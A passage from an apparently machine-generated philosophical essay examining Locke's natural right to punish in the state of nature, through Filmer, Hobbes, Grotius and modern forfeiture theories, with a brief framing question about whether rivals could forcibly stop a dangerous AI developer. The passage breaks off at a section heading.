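# Locke's natural right to enforce law where no government can, and its bearing on AI

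## The state of nature and the terms of the question

John Locke (1632–1704) was an English philosopher whose political writings became a main source for later ideas of natural rights, government by consent and the right of revolution. In his *Second Treatise of Government*, published anonymously in 1689, he argued that where people have no government in common, every one of them may punish anyone who breaks the moral law. He expected some readers to find this doctrine "very strange". Locke called the right to punish the executive power of the law of nature, and it is now usually called the natural executive right. It covers wrongs against strangers as well as oneself, and nobody needs an office or a commission to hold it.

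The doctrine bears on the open question of whether anyone able to stop a dangerous act may do so, by force if necessary, when no authority can. Artificial intelligence (AI) may present such a case. Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems, is about to create something that could endanger people everywhere, and no court or government with authority over everyone concerned can forbid it. Another state or a rival developer might then claim to act as Locke's enforcer. Whether that claim is justified depends on what the right is, whether anyone has it, and whether the situation is really as supposed.

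### Locke's quarrel with Filmer

Locke came to the right to punish through an argument about kings. Sir Robert Filmer wrote the royalist tract *Patriarcha* around 1640, though it was not printed until 1680. In it he held that God made Adam lord over his descendants, and that later rulers inherited this lordship. Filmer admitted that kings are not the natural fathers of their subjects, but he thought they count as heirs of the first fathers. Even a king who gained the crown by usurpation or election, in his view, holds a father's authority and no other kind. On this view people are born subjects. The opposite view, that mankind is born free, alarmed Filmer because other writers had used it to argue that the people first gave kings their power and so may punish or depose a king who breaks the law.

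Locke spent the first of his two treatises refuting Filmer's claim that kings inherit their authority from Adam. Filmer had complained that natural liberty was a new idea, and Locke retorted in *Of Government* that it would be hard to find any age or country but their own in which people had asserted monarchy by divine right. The second treatise opens by summarizing Locke's case in four steps. Adam had no such authority. Even if he had, his heirs had no right to it. Even if they had, no law settles in every case who the right heir is. Even if some law did, nobody any longer knows which is the eldest line of Adam's descendants. Locke concludes that no living ruler can derive a title from Adam.

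Locke did not want to conclude that all government rests on force, so he needed another source for political power. He defined this power as a right to make laws with penalties of death, and so with all lesser penalties, and to use the community's force to carry out those laws and defend the community from foreign injury, all for the public good. This definition includes a power to punish. If rulers do not inherit that power, they must get it some other way, and Locke's answer is that it comes from individuals, who had it before there were any rulers. His theory of government therefore depends a good deal on the strange doctrine.

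### A relation between parties

People are in a state of nature with one another when they have no common judge, meaning an authority that both sides of a dispute are subject to and can appeal to. Each may act and dispose of his possessions as he thinks fit, without asking anyone's permission, and none has more power or jurisdiction than another. But the law of nature already limits their freedom. Locke holds that this moral law binds everyone and that anyone can discover it by reason. It forbids harming another person "in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". Locke bases it partly on the religious claim that human beings are God's workmanship and property, so no one may treat others as if they existed for his use.

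Interpreters disagree about how much the law of nature demands. Locke writes in section 6 that everyone ought, as much as he can, to preserve the rest of mankind. Eric Mack, in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential John Locke* (2022), takes this to mean only that people must leave one another's persons and possessions alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, most scholars also find in Locke a duty to help preserve others, including a duty of charity towards those who have no other way to live. If Mack is right, people may restrain someone on mankind's behalf only for invading the rights of others, and merely making the world less safe may not qualify. On the wider reading, more kinds of conduct could count as breaches.

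A. John Simmons reads Locke's state of nature as a relation between parties, so that A may be in it with B but not with C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts this with the reading of the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who took Locke to be describing the earliest societies. Locke's examples support Simmons's reading. One is a foreigner visiting a country with a good government to which he has never consented. Another is a Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the woods of America. The bargain binds them, since people have a duty to keep faith simply as people, but they remain in the state of nature, which only an agreement to form one political community can end. Goldwin (1976), in *Locke's State of Nature in Political Society*, likewise argues that the state of nature is for Locke a fact of the present and the future as well as the past, and Locke himself wrote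 that the rulers of independent states are always in it. We can work out what two parties owe each other from the fact that they are in a state of nature, but not whether they are rich or poor, or whether they get on.

Violence marks a different relation, the state of war. In chapter III of the *Second Treatise of Government*, this state begins when someone uses force without right against another person, or declares a settled design to do so rather than making a threat in a moment of passion. Trying to get someone into one's absolute power also begins it, because the victim has reason to think that a man who would take his freedom would take everything else too.

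Locke thinks people can live peacefully for years without a common judge, and that even two subjects of the same king can be at war for a few minutes, as when one robs the other on a road. A man who has lost everything he owns to a thief must go to court, but he may kill a thief who attacks him only to take his horse or coat, because the law cannot intervene in time and could not give him back his life. War between fellow subjects ends when the force stops, since the courts can deal with the rest, but where there is no common judge it continues until the aggressor offers peace on terms that repair the wrong and make the innocent party safe for the future.

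In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state of nature as a war of every man against every man, because he held that no act is unjust until a sovereign issues commands and can enforce them. Locke agreed that peace needs rules people can rely on, as Mack (2022) explains in *The State of Nature and the Law of Nature*. But Locke denied that there must be a sovereign before there can be such rules.

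### Defence, reparation, punishment and prevention

"Stopping" a wrongdoer can mean any of four things. Defence is force that stops an attack under way or about to begin. Reparation is compensation that the injured party takes or demands from whoever caused the loss. Punishment is harm imposed on an offender for a past offence, and for Locke its purpose is to restrain the offender and deter others. Prevention, as used here, is force against a person who has not yet done wrong and is not about to, in order to avert a wrong he may do later.

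Mack uses the story of a stolen goat to distinguish reparation from punishment, and a longer version can also cover defence and prevention. Abe, Bea and Cal are strangers on an island with no government, and Bea has a goat. Suppose first that Abe comes at her with a club to get it. Bea may defend herself, and Cal may help her. On Locke's view she may even kill Abe, even if he has not yet hurt her and says he wants only the goat, because she has no reason to suppose that a man who forces her into his power would stop there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes broad agreement in morality and law, strict pacifists apart, that defensive harm can be permissible. Its example, though, is a would-be murderer whom the victim can stop only by killing him. Killing a man who wants a goat is harder to justify, and Locke's argument for it depends heavily on what the thief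 might do next.

Now suppose Abe takes the goat at night without meeting anyone, so there is no attack left to repel. Bea may fetch the goat from his yard or threaten him until he returns it. If he has already eaten it, she may take something else of his, and Mack suggests a dozen chickens. This is reparation, and only Bea can demand or waive it. Cal may help her collect if he thinks her demand is just, but he cannot collect on his own account.

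Handing over the chickens settles things between Abe and Bea, but not between Abe and everyone else. Locke argues that anyone may punish a breach of the law of nature, so Cal may punish Abe just as Bea may, although Cal has lost nothing. It seems to follow that Bea can waive the chickens but cannot pardon Abe on Cal's behalf. Locke does not always separate reparation from punishment this clearly. In section 8 he gives reparation and restraint as the two reasons for the kind of harm "we call punishment", and Pomona College's *Locke on Rights* (2024), a set of teaching notes, accordingly counts the victim's right to reparation as one of two natural rights to punish. But in section 11 Locke calls punishment and reparation "two distinct rights" and gives them to different people, which is reason enough to keep the two terms separate.

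Last, suppose that Abe has taken nothing, but he is strong and hungry and has been eyeing the goat. May Bea or Cal tie him up now, to be safe? Locke wants punishment to prevent future crimes, but the people he would punish have already committed one. Section 6 forbids taking or impairing another's life, liberty or goods except to do justice on an offender. If Abe announces that he means to kill Bea for her goat, he has declared a design upon her life and is at war with her even before he attacks. Without such a declaration, by word or action, it is hard to find anything in Locke's two chapters that would let her tie him up.

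The line between defence and prevention is less firm than this suggests. Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that all self-defence comes before the act it is meant to stop. Even when Abe's club is in the air, Bea is acting on a prediction that he will strike, and Alexander complains that almost nobody in a very large literature has worked out how probable the attack has to be. Lawyers have traditionally asked whether the attack is imminent. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping that test because, if force is the only way to stop an unlawful attack, a rule that makes the defender wait deprives him of his only defence. The article ends by suggesting that the same reasoning bears on preventive war, meaning war against threats that are not imminent.

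The condition "really is the only way" is important. When an attack is still weeks away, another remedy may turn up, and the forecast is more likely to be wrong. Requiring the attack to be imminent is a rough safeguard against both risks. On the island, the first risk is smaller because there is no court or constable to step in. The second is just as large, and Bea has only herself and Cal to check her forecast.

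### Permission, claim and authority

"Cal has a right to punish Abe" can mean several things, and how much the natural executive right gives its holder depends on which is meant. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished the elements of rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the standard definitions. Cal has a permission (Hohfeld's word is "privilege") to punish Abe if he has no duty not to. He has a claim that others not resist if they owe him a duty not to resist. He has a power, also Hohfeld's term, if he can change other people's duties. Authority to bind others is a power of this kind. For example, a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a duty he did not have before.

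If two people each have only a permission, they can fight without either doing wrong. Under Hobbes's right of nature, for example, Bea may defend her life and Abe may still try to take it. Locke's rights to life, liberty and possessions are claims, which put everyone else under a duty. Punishment takes from people the things they have a claim to, so Locke has to explain how anyone could be permitted to punish, a point made in Pomona College teaching notes on the subject.

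Locke's explanation relies partly on forfeiture, the loss of a right through one's own wrongdoing. When Abe steals, he loses some of his claim against harm, so Bea and Cal lose the corresponding duty and may punish him. So far, this gives Cal only a permission. It does not show that Abe must submit, or that a fourth islander who honestly believes Abe is innocent must let Cal hit him. A Lockean can reply that anyone who resists a just punishment is using force without right, which would also give Cal a claim against resistance. This is plausible for Abe, who knows what he did, but less plausible for the bystander, who does not.

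Even with a claim, Cal is not anyone's ruler. If he announces that every goat must wear a bell from tomorrow, no one acquires a duty to comply. Political philosophers draw the same distinction for states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes being justified in issuing and enforcing directives from having the power to create duties by issuing them; foreign governments, for instance, have a duty not to interfere with a legitimate state but no duty to obey it. No one in Locke's state of nature has authority in the captain's sense, because jurisdiction there is equal and reciprocal until people agree otherwise. Locke's phrase "executive power" can suggest such authority to a modern reader, but it only allows Cal to enforce the law of nature as he understands it. He cannot add to that law, and his understanding of it does not bind Abe or Bea any more than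 theirs binds him.

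## Locke's argument that anyone may punish

Locke gives his reasons for thinking that Cal has even this limited right in sections 7 to 13 of the *Second Treatise of Government*. He goes quickly and leaves some steps for the reader to supply. Written out in order, the main argument runs like this:

1. The law of nature binds everyone in the state of nature, and its purpose is the peace and preservation of mankind.
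2. A law for people in this world would be "in vain" if nobody had the power to enforce it.
3. The law of nature is not in vain, so somebody in the state of nature may enforce it.
4. People in the state of nature are equals, and none has jurisdiction over another.
5. So whatever one person may do to enforce the law, everyone may do.
6. Someone who breaks the law of nature shows that he does not live by reason, and this makes him a danger to the whole species as well as to his victim.
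7. Everyone has a right to preserve mankind, and so to restrain or, where necessary, destroy what endangers it.
8. By breaking the law, the offender has lost his own protection against harm of this kind.
9. So everyone may punish him, as far as restraint and deterrence require.

The first five steps are an argument about enforcement and the last four are an argument about danger. Neither argument depends on the other. Locke adds a separate argument about foreigners in section 9. In section 13 he considers the objection that people judge badly in their own cases, and largely accepts it.

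### Whether the law would be in vain

Locke held that God enforces the law of nature with rewards and punishments after death, as *Self-Ownership and Despotism* (Olsthoorn 2020) explains. So when he says the law would be in vain without an enforcer, he must mean one on earth, who can protect the innocent and restrain offenders. That is reasonable as far as it goes, because the threat of hell deters only people who believe in it and remember it in time, and it does not protect anyone's property now.

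Readers who do not share Locke's theology have less reason to accept that the law of nature is not in vain. A divine lawmaker who wanted people to be safe would presumably leave them some means of safety. But if nobody made the moral law, nobody designed it to work, and theft could be wrong even though no one may do anything to thieves. People already accept some duties that no one may enforce. Ingratitude is wrong, for example, but nobody may force the ungrateful to say thank you. A secular Lockean can still argue that rights to life and property are different, because they would be worth little if everyone had to stand by while others violated them. I find that plausible, but it is a weaker premise than Locke's.

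Even if the law needs some enforcement, it may not need punishment. Suppose the islanders may only fight off thieves and recover stolen goods. The law then has some effect, but it deters badly. If Bea catches Abe half the time and he only has to return the goat, he gains half a goat on average from every theft. Locke says in section 12 that the penalty should make the offence "an ill bargain to the offender", and restitution alone will not do that unless thieves almost never get away. So Locke has a good reason to want punishment as well as defence and reparation. But this shows only that a right to punish would be useful, not that anyone has it.

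### From someone to everyone

Locke argues from equality that if anyone may punish an offender in the state of nature, everyone may. This does not follow from logic alone, because one person could have a right that others lack. But if Bea may punish an offender and Cal may not, something must distinguish Bea from Cal, and in the state of nature, where people are equal, it cannot be rank.

It could be something else, however, such as the fact that Bea owned the goat. Locke thinks this gives her a right to reparation that Cal lacks, and he sees no conflict between that right and natural equality. Letting only victims punish would not conflict with natural equality either, since anyone who suffered a theft would have the same right.

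Equality is also compatible with a right that people hold only together. Twelve jurors are equals, for example, but none of them may convict alone. Locke could answer that strangers in the woods, like his Swiss and Indian, have no way to summon a jury, so a right they could use only jointly would leave the law without an enforcer. This is a good answer for those two, but a weaker one for three islanders who could easily meet, or for governments that already keep ambassadors in one another's capitals.

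A more basic difficulty is that equality shows only that the islanders are all in the same position, so either all of them may punish or none may. Most writers before Locke would have said none. According to Olsthoorn, they thought that punishing someone presupposes political authority over him, so a right of equals to punish one another made no sense. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist and Locke's exact contemporary, held much the same view. Locke's equality premise cannot settle this dispute, because both sides accept it. He must also show that at least one person in the state of nature may punish, and if the "in vain" premise is shaky, he has to rely on the argument from danger.

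### Why an offence concerns strangers

According to section 8, a breach of the law of nature is "a trespass against the whole species". The offender has shown that he lives by a rule other than reason, so nobody can rely on him to leave them alone. I think this is the better of the two arguments because it explains why Cal may punish Abe. If Abe threatens everyone, the argument needs no extra step to show that everyone, and not just someone, may punish him.

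The strength of Locke's argument depends on the offence. A pirate who robs any ship he meets is a danger to anyone who sails. But a hungry man who steals a loaf once and is ashamed the next morning still accepts the rule he broke, so it is an exaggeration to say that he has declared himself to live by a different one. Locke nevertheless allows anyone to punish even "the lesser breaches of that law".

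Danger and guilt also do not always occur together. A murderer who has since lost the use of his arms threatens nobody, yet Locke would let anyone punish him as an example to others. A stranger with plague threatens everyone on the island but has done nothing wrong. The islanders might be justified in keeping him on his boat, but that would not be punishment.

The right to preserve mankind is not enough by itself to justify punishment, as deterrence shows most clearly. That right alone would allow the islanders to hang an innocent man whom everyone believed to be guilty, since this would frighten other thieves just as well. Section 6 forbids that, so Locke needs the further premise that the offender, unlike the innocent man, has lost his protection. He supports this premise in chapter II mostly with comparisons. He says that the criminal quits "the principles of human nature", and that people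 may destroy a murderer as they would a lion or a tiger. But the comparison with wild animals fits poorly with his view that punishment should also make the offender repent, since animals cannot repent.

Locke also cites Cain, who says after murdering his brother that everyone who finds him will kill him. Locke takes this as proof that God wrote the right to punish in the hearts of all mankind. The citation is an unlucky choice, because in Genesis God responds by putting a mark on Cain so that nobody will kill him.

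### The argument from foreigners

Locke seems to have known that these arguments would not persuade everyone, because in section 9 he challenges his critics to explain why a country's magistrates may punish a foreigner, even with death, for a crime he commits there. The critics agree that the magistrates may do this. But a country's laws get their authority from its own people, and the foreigner is not one of them. Locke writes that the lawmakers of England, France or Holland are to an Indian "men without authority". So the magistrates' right to punish the foreigner cannot come from the law of the land. Locke concludes that it is the right every person naturally has over every other.

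The obvious reply is that visitors consent to a country's laws by coming. Locke cannot easily reject this, because in section 119 he holds that even travelling freely on the highway gives tacit consent, which obliges a person to obey the government for as long as he is there. On that view, an Indian who has walked down an English road is subject to English law, so his case does not support a natural right to punish.

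But tacit consent does not cover every case. A castaway did not choose to land, and neither did a captive brought ashore in chains. A raider who crosses the border at night to burn a farm has consented to nothing, yet few people would deny that the local court may punish him if it catches him. And if tacit consent is not real consent, as many of Locke's readers have thought, the argument from foreigners extends to most citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Simmons's view that Locke's own principles push towards "philosophical anarchism", according to which most people have no moral duty to obey their government because they never really agreed to do so. Most citizens would then be in roughly the same position towards their own magistrates as Locke's Indian is towards the English ones, and those magistrates could punish them only by the right that everybody has.

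Another reply is that a state has jurisdiction over whatever happens within its borders, whoever does it. The Lockean will ask where this jurisdiction comes from. For Locke, people who join a commonwealth put their land as well as themselves under its government. But a landowner may only set conditions for his guests and turn out those who break them. He has no right to hang them, and a thousand landowners who pool their land do not acquire that right unless each already had some right to punish. Bas van der Vossen, whom the encyclopedia entry also discusses, suggests that treaties between governments fix their borders. Such treaties may settle where France ends, but they do not bind an Indian whose people never signed one.

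The territorial reply is stronger if its defenders say that reasonably just courts have authority over anyone within their reach, whether or not he has agreed. This view is respectable, but it is incompatible with the idea that political authority needs consent. Locke was arguing with people who accepted that idea or whom he hoped to persuade of it.

Territory and consent explain why states may punish foreigners for smuggling, overstaying a visa or fishing without a licence. Few of these acts break the law of nature, so Locke's argument gives a magistrate no right to punish them. Whatever does give him that right will also cover most murders by visitors, which makes the natural right unnecessary in ordinary cases. It still helps justify punishing castaways, raiders and criminals who fled from elsewhere.

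The last step, from magistrates to everyone, also assumes that a government can have no power over a stranger beyond what individuals had before they formed it. A critic could say that an organised public body with courts and rules of evidence acquires a right to punish that none of its members had alone. Locke rules this out with the principle that nobody can give more power than he has. The principle is plausible for gifts, but much of the disagreement between Locke and his opponents is about whether it holds for everything that people do together.

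### Everyone's right or the victim's

Locke may not always have meant the right to belong to everyone. Simmons (1991), in *Locke and the right to punish*, found two accounts of the right in Locke's work. In the first, every person has it. In the second, the criminal creates the right by committing the crime and forfeits his own protection only to the victim, so only the victim may punish, though he may enlist willing helpers. Müller (2019), in *International Crimes and the Right to Punish*, turns these accounts into rival hypotheses about who may punish. The general right hypothesis is that each person may punish offenders, and the special right hypothesis is that only those whom the offender has harmed may do so.

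On the island, if the right is general, Bea cannot pardon Abe on Cal's behalf. If it is special, she can, and Cal may not act until she asks him. But if Abe kills Bea, nobody is left to hold a special right unless someone can inherit it or exercise it for her. Yet murder is Locke's chief example in section 11, where he says that every man may kill a murderer.

Simmons (1994), in *Locke on the Death Penalty*, cites sections 23 and 172 as places where Locke writes as if the victim had a special right, but finds the general account, on which anyone may punish, more defensible. Most of the text supports the general account. In section 11, Locke states outright that the right of punishing "is in every body". Where he mentions helpers, he is discussing reparation and defence, not punishment. In section 10 they help the victim recover his losses, and in section 16 anyone who "joins with him in his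 defence" may kill the attacker.

Section 23 is harder to explain away. There Locke describes a criminal who has forfeited his life to a particular person, who may spare him and make him a slave. Olsthoorn argues that the slave's labour is compensation for the injury, so only the injured party may take it, while anyone may still kill the criminal as a punishment. He adds an explanation from Roman law, which treats rights in things differently from rights against persons. If I lose my right to money you owe me, that affects only the two of us. But an owner has a right in a thing against everyone, so if he loses the thing, he loses that right against everyone. Locke writes that criminals forfeit their lives, as one forfeits a thing, so everyone's duty to leave them alone ends at the same time.

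I think this settles, or nearly settles, the question of interpretation, but it doesn't explain why Cal may be the one to act. Forfeiture explains why Abe has no grounds for complaint, but it doesn't by itself give any particular person a right to harm him. Simmons's answer, which Olsthoorn quotes with approval, is that God has authorised mankind to enforce His law in the state of nature. On this view, the right comes from God, and the offender's liability is only a condition of it. Anyone who leaves God out has to find another source for the right, or go back to equality and the preservation of mankind, which may not be enough.

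The choice between the two accounts matters today for international courts. Müller asks how such a court should answer a defendant who asks by what right it tries him. Some writers answer that his crimes harmed humanity itself, which makes every human being a victim and turns the special right into something like a general one. Locke's remark about a trespass against the whole species could support the same answer, but it would then make every breach of the law of nature, even the theft of a goat, a crime against humanity. Others answer that any court may try him because anyone may punish. Müller thinks both answers fail as they stand and defends a modified version of the general one, in which international institutions hold a responsibility for punishment that has a democratic basis. *The Right to Punish* (Müller 2024) is a book-length study of these courts' authority.

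Simmons draws a bolder conclusion in a note to *Locke on the Death Penalty*. He argues that outsiders never agreed to leave punishment to a country's magistrate, as its citizens may have, so they still have the right to punish crimes committed there unless a worldwide treaty provides otherwise. He takes this to justify proceedings like the Nuremberg trials, in which foreigners punished people for moral wrongs that were not illegal where and when they committed them. Alex Tuckness, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also sets out, is more hesitant to extend this right to governments. Locke often says that a government must use its power to protect its own people, and they may never have agreed to let it risk their lives to punish crimes against strangers. It would follow, oddly, that a private person may punish a foreign tyrant even when that person's government may not.

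### Two modern versions

Many recent philosophers keep the idea of forfeiture and drop the theology. Christopher Heath Wellman defended a theory of this kind in *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment* (2017). In its simplest form, the wrongdoer entirely loses the claim against punishment, so everyone has the right to punish, including victims, neighbours and even a passing sailor who enjoys hurting thieves.

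Simmons is willing to accept much of this. According to *On the State's Exclusive Right to Punish*, he concludes that a state could have the exclusive right to punish only if all its citizens had voluntarily handed over their own right, which is true of no existing state. Wellman starts from the same Lockean premises but rejects that conclusion. Both still need to explain why Abe, by wronging Bea, should lose his claim against Cal. Locke could say that Abe had offended God and mankind. Without that explanation, it seems natural to think that Abe owes something to Bea and that his relations with Cal are unchanged.

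The unilateral authority theory of punishment builds on this thought. People with rights can set the terms on which others may interact with them. If Abe wants Bea's goat, she can give it to him, name a price, or refuse to sell, and Abe can walk away if he does not like the terms. But if he takes the goat without asking, he gives up his part in the negotiation, and Bea may set the terms by herself. On this theory, Abe loses an immunity, which is his protection against having someone else change his rights. He keeps his claim against punishment until Bea decides to remove it.

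The theory gives the right to the victim first. Bea may demand a penalty, compensation, or that Abe take a course in goat-keeping, or she may demand nothing. Cal may not punish Abe if she objects. If Abe has killed her, Cal may act on her behalf, as long as he reasonably tries to do what she would have wanted. A guardian decides for a child, and under a government the state decides for its citizens. The theory therefore excludes vigilantes, which the simple forfeiture theory has trouble doing. In effect, it revives the special right and adds a way to handle murder.

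The theory's weakness is that it seems to give Bea too much discretion. She could have refused to let Abe pinch her, whatever he offered, but it would be monstrous to conclude that she may do anything she likes to him if he pinches her. Supporters reply that a wrongdoer's liability depends on how culpable he was, and that a general duty to treat people humanely also limits what victims may impose. Both limits are sensible, but the second has to come from outside the theory.

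Victor Tadros has proposed a third account, meant to explain why a thief may be made an example. On his view, a wrongdoer owes his victim a remedy, and one remedy is to protect her from future harm. Punishing him to deter others is a way of making him provide that protection. This supplies the explanation Locke left out when he spoke of terrifying others by the offender's example. But here too the duty is owed to the victim first, and Tadros needs several further steps to extend the protection to everyone else.

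### Who fixes the penalty

Suppose, though, that Locke is right and both Bea and Cal may punish Abe. Bea thinks two days tied to a tree is about right, and Cal thinks a flogging is. Neither has to defer to the other, so after Abe has served his two days, Cal comes to flog him.

Locke can say that a second punishment for the same crime is wrong if the first was enough to restrain and deter, because the right to punish extends no further than that. But somebody has to decide whether the first was enough, and the law of nature has no published scale of penalties. Locke insists that this law is as plain to a rational person as the written laws of states, or plainer, but he declines to go into "its measures of punishment". The right lets each person act on their own view of the proper penalty without making anyone's view authoritative.

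Judges, unlike Bea and Cal, can change what other people may do by passing a sentence. When a court sentences a man to two years in prison, the jailer must release him after two years, and everyone else must leave him alone. Passing such a sentence therefore takes a power in Hohfeld's sense as well as a permission. Müller similarly separates the authority of those who punish from the question of whether punishment is justified at all.

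Locke might accept all this, since the lack of a settled penalty is a good reason to set up a court. But it weakens his argument from foreigners in section 9. If nobody can give more power than he has, individuals cannot give a government the authority to fix penalties, which they lack. The government must get that authority from their agreement to accept its sentences, and the Indian in Locke's example has made no such agreement. At best, then, the argument shows that English magistrates may punish him as any bystander might, but it does not explain their power to sentence him.

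Under the unilateral authority theory, the victim has the power to set the penalty. This works only because the theory picks out one person. A system in which everyone on the island had the authority to fix Abe's sentence would be unworkable, so a right that everyone holds must carry little authority.

### Grotius and the Portuguese ship

Locke called his doctrine strange, but it was not quite new. The main earlier defender of a natural right to punish, the Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius (1583–1645), first worked out his view for a client. Van Ittersum (2006) relates in *Grotius on Prize and Booty* that the Dutch captain Jacob van Heemskerck captured a Portuguese merchant ship, the *Santa Catarina*, in the Strait of Singapore on 25 February 1603. The ship and its cargo fetched more than three million guilders at auction in Amsterdam, or about £300,000 at the time.

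Van Heemskerck had no commission to attack the Portuguese. His employers had sent him to trade, and had forbidden force except in self-defence or to recover damages. Their firm had since merged into the new Dutch East India Company, and in September 1604 an Amsterdam court awarded the prize jointly to the company and the crew. The directors still wanted public support, at home and from the kings of France and England, so they asked Grotius for a short pamphlet, but he gave them a treatise of 163 closely written leaves.

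One of his arguments was that Van Heemskerck had acted for the Dutch state in a public war, but few other governments accepted that the rebellious Dutch provinces were a sovereign state. His other argument did not depend on a state. He held that the law of nature guarantees freedom of trade and navigation, and that private people may enforce it themselves where there is no independent and effective judge. A trading company may therefore wage a private war, even against the agents of a king, and punish them for breaking the law of nature. No magistrate could call the Portuguese to account on the high seas, so it fell to the company to do it.

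Grotius admitted that the Portuguese had never harmed Van Heemskerck himself, but he pointed to their treatment of other Dutchmen and of the peoples who traded with the Dutch, including the execution of seventeen Dutch sailors at Macao in 1602. In *Commentary on the Law of Prize and Booty*, he also held that creditors may recover a state's debts from the property of its subjects, even innocent ones. He wrote in the same passage that the law of nations puts public bodies and private companies "in the same category". That remark was about who must pay for losses, but it fits his larger case, in which a company could do nearly everything a state could.

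The doctrine may still be correct even though a lawyer was paid to argue for it, but this history gives an early example of how the right to punish might work in practice. The company decided that the Portuguese were guilty, punished them, and kept a share of the proceeds. Van Ittersum also records that Grotius, after defending freedom of trade against the Portuguese, drafted letters for the directors that promised Asian rulers military support and asked them to sell their spices only to the Dutch.

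Most of the treatise stayed in manuscript until the nineteenth century, so Locke is unlikely to have known it. He could have read the more cautious version in Grotius's *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). In its chapter *On Punishments*, Grotius says reason shows that the guilty should be punished but not who should punish them. Locke's argument has the same gap between "someone" and "everyone". Grotius thinks reason suggests that a superior is the most suitable person to punish, but does not strictly require it. By the law of nature, an individual may punish if he has good judgment and is not guilty of a similar offence.

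Once states had appointed judges, this liberty mostly ended. It survives in places without courts, such as the open sea. Grotius tells with apparent approval how the young Julius Caesar, after a governor ignored his complaint, fitted out ships on his own account and crucified the pirates who had held him for ransom. But Grotius also warns that it is unsafe for a private Christian to punish anyone, especially by death. He praises the custom of giving pirate-hunters a public commission, so that they do a public duty rather than act on their own authority, though van Heemskerck had sailed without such a commission.

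Grotius thought that the right to punish on behalf of strangers now belongs chiefly to sovereigns. In his view, kings may make war over gross violations of the law of nature even when the victims are not their subjects, because kings have inherited the liberty that individuals once had and answer to no one on earth. Francisco de Vitoria and other Spanish theologians held that a ruler may punish only those who have injured his own people or who fall under his jurisdiction. Grotius replied that no state could then punish another by a just war, though all nations accept that states can. Locke's argument from the punishment of foreigners has the same form, since both men start from a kind of punishment that their opponents already accept and conclude that a natural right must justify it.

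Locke dropped most of the qualifications that Grotius had added in 1625. In the *Second Treatise*, the punisher need not be a superior, be free of similar guilt, or hold a commission, and a Christian has no special reason to refrain from punishing.

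## The limits Locke set on the right

Grotius restricted who may punish, whereas Locke let everyone punish but limited how much harm a punisher may do, when he may start using force and when he must stop, and what he may take from people he defeats. Locke scattered these limits through the *Second Treatise of Government*, with several in its chapters on war, conquest and tyranny.

### How much harm

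Anyone who catches a criminal has temporary power over him, but Locke says in section 8 that this is "no absolute or arbitrary power". The captor may punish only as "calm reason and conscience dictate", not according to his own "passionate heats", and only in proportion to the offence. This rules out cruelty and any penalty that serves only to satisfy the punisher's anger.

In section 8, Locke allows harm only for reparation and restraint, so harm that serves neither purpose is unlawful, however wicked the offender. He applies the same rule to governments. In section 159 he says rulers should spare even the guilty where this does the innocent no harm, and in section 171 that no severity is lawful except against people so corrupt that they threaten the rest. In the same section, he derives the ruler's power from the power each person had in the state of nature, so the restriction must bind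 Bea and Cal as well.

In section 12 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke says a punisher may go as far as will make the offence an "ill bargain to the offender", give him cause to repent and frighten others out of copying him. Lesser offences should usually need lesser penalties to achieve this. Brian Calvert wrote an article to correct the belief that Locke favoured death for a wide range of crimes. Simmons disputes much else in the article, but grants in *Locke on the Death Penalty* that Calvert largely succeeded. Locke does, however, allow anyone in the state of nature to punish an offence as severely as a commonwealth could.

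A punisher who judges wrongly is "answerable for it to the rest of mankind" (section 13). Locke says this to show that the state of nature is better than absolute monarchy, where subjects must put up with whatever the king decides. He does not explain what answering to mankind involves, but the only obvious possibility under his theory is that others may treat the punisher as an offender. If Cal flogs Abe for a theft Abe did not commit, Cal has harmed an innocent man and so has broken the law of nature. Abe may demand reparation, and anyone may punish Cal.

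That seems right if Cal was malicious or reckless. Locke treated offenders as dangerous because they had shown that they live by a rule other than reason. If Cal took care and made an honest mistake, he has not shown this. Abe should still get his reparation, but it is hard to see why Cal should be flogged in turn.

### When force may begin

Locke allows punishment only after an offence, but he allows defence as soon as someone declares, by word or action, a "sedate settled design" on another's life (section 16). Tunick (2014), in *John Locke and the right to bear arms*, points out that even in the state of nature people may not kill strangers just because they might become threats, since section 6 requires people to preserve others when their own survival is not at stake.

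A design that someone declares only by his actions is harder to recognise. Locke's best example is in his discussion of tyrants in section 210. The passengers on a ship notice that the captain keeps steering for Algiers, where corsairs sold captives as slaves. Cross winds, leaks and a shortage of men and provisions sometimes force him off that course, but he always returns to it. Locke asks how the passengers could help concluding that the captain is taking them there. They need not wait until they arrive to resist. In section 220 Locke says that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, and that it is mockery to tell them they may act like free men once their chains are on.

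So Locke does allow force before an attack, if a long and consistent course of conduct makes the intent plain. But he is writing about subjects and their rulers, and he relies on the subjects' reluctance to rebel. He thinks most people will put up with a great deal and will not rise until the majority feels the danger (sections 168 and 230). On the island, Bea has no majority to convince before she acts against Abe.

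Force that leaves no time to appeal to a judge also justifies force in return, as with the thief who wants only a horse or coat. In section 207, Locke shows how little the sum at stake matters. A traveller may kill a man who demands his purse at sword-point, even if the traveller has less than twelve pence on him. But if he hands someone £100 to hold while he dismounts, and the man refuses to return it and draws his sword to keep it, the traveller may not even hurt him, because a court can recover the money.

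Locke's traveller has no duty to retreat before using deadly force. Tunick notes that this is more permissive than the old English common law, which required people in fear of death to "retreat to the wall" first.

The rule is strict only where there are courts. In section 181 Locke considers people who have no common judge, and says that someone who gets a thing by fraud and then keeps it by force has started a war, just as if he had taken it by force, and has forfeited his life. So in the woods of America, the victim may kill the man with the £100, whom nobody may hurt on an English road. The thief cases seem to set a test of urgency, but that test excludes very little in the state of nature, because there is no judge to appeal to, however much time the victim has.

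### When force must end

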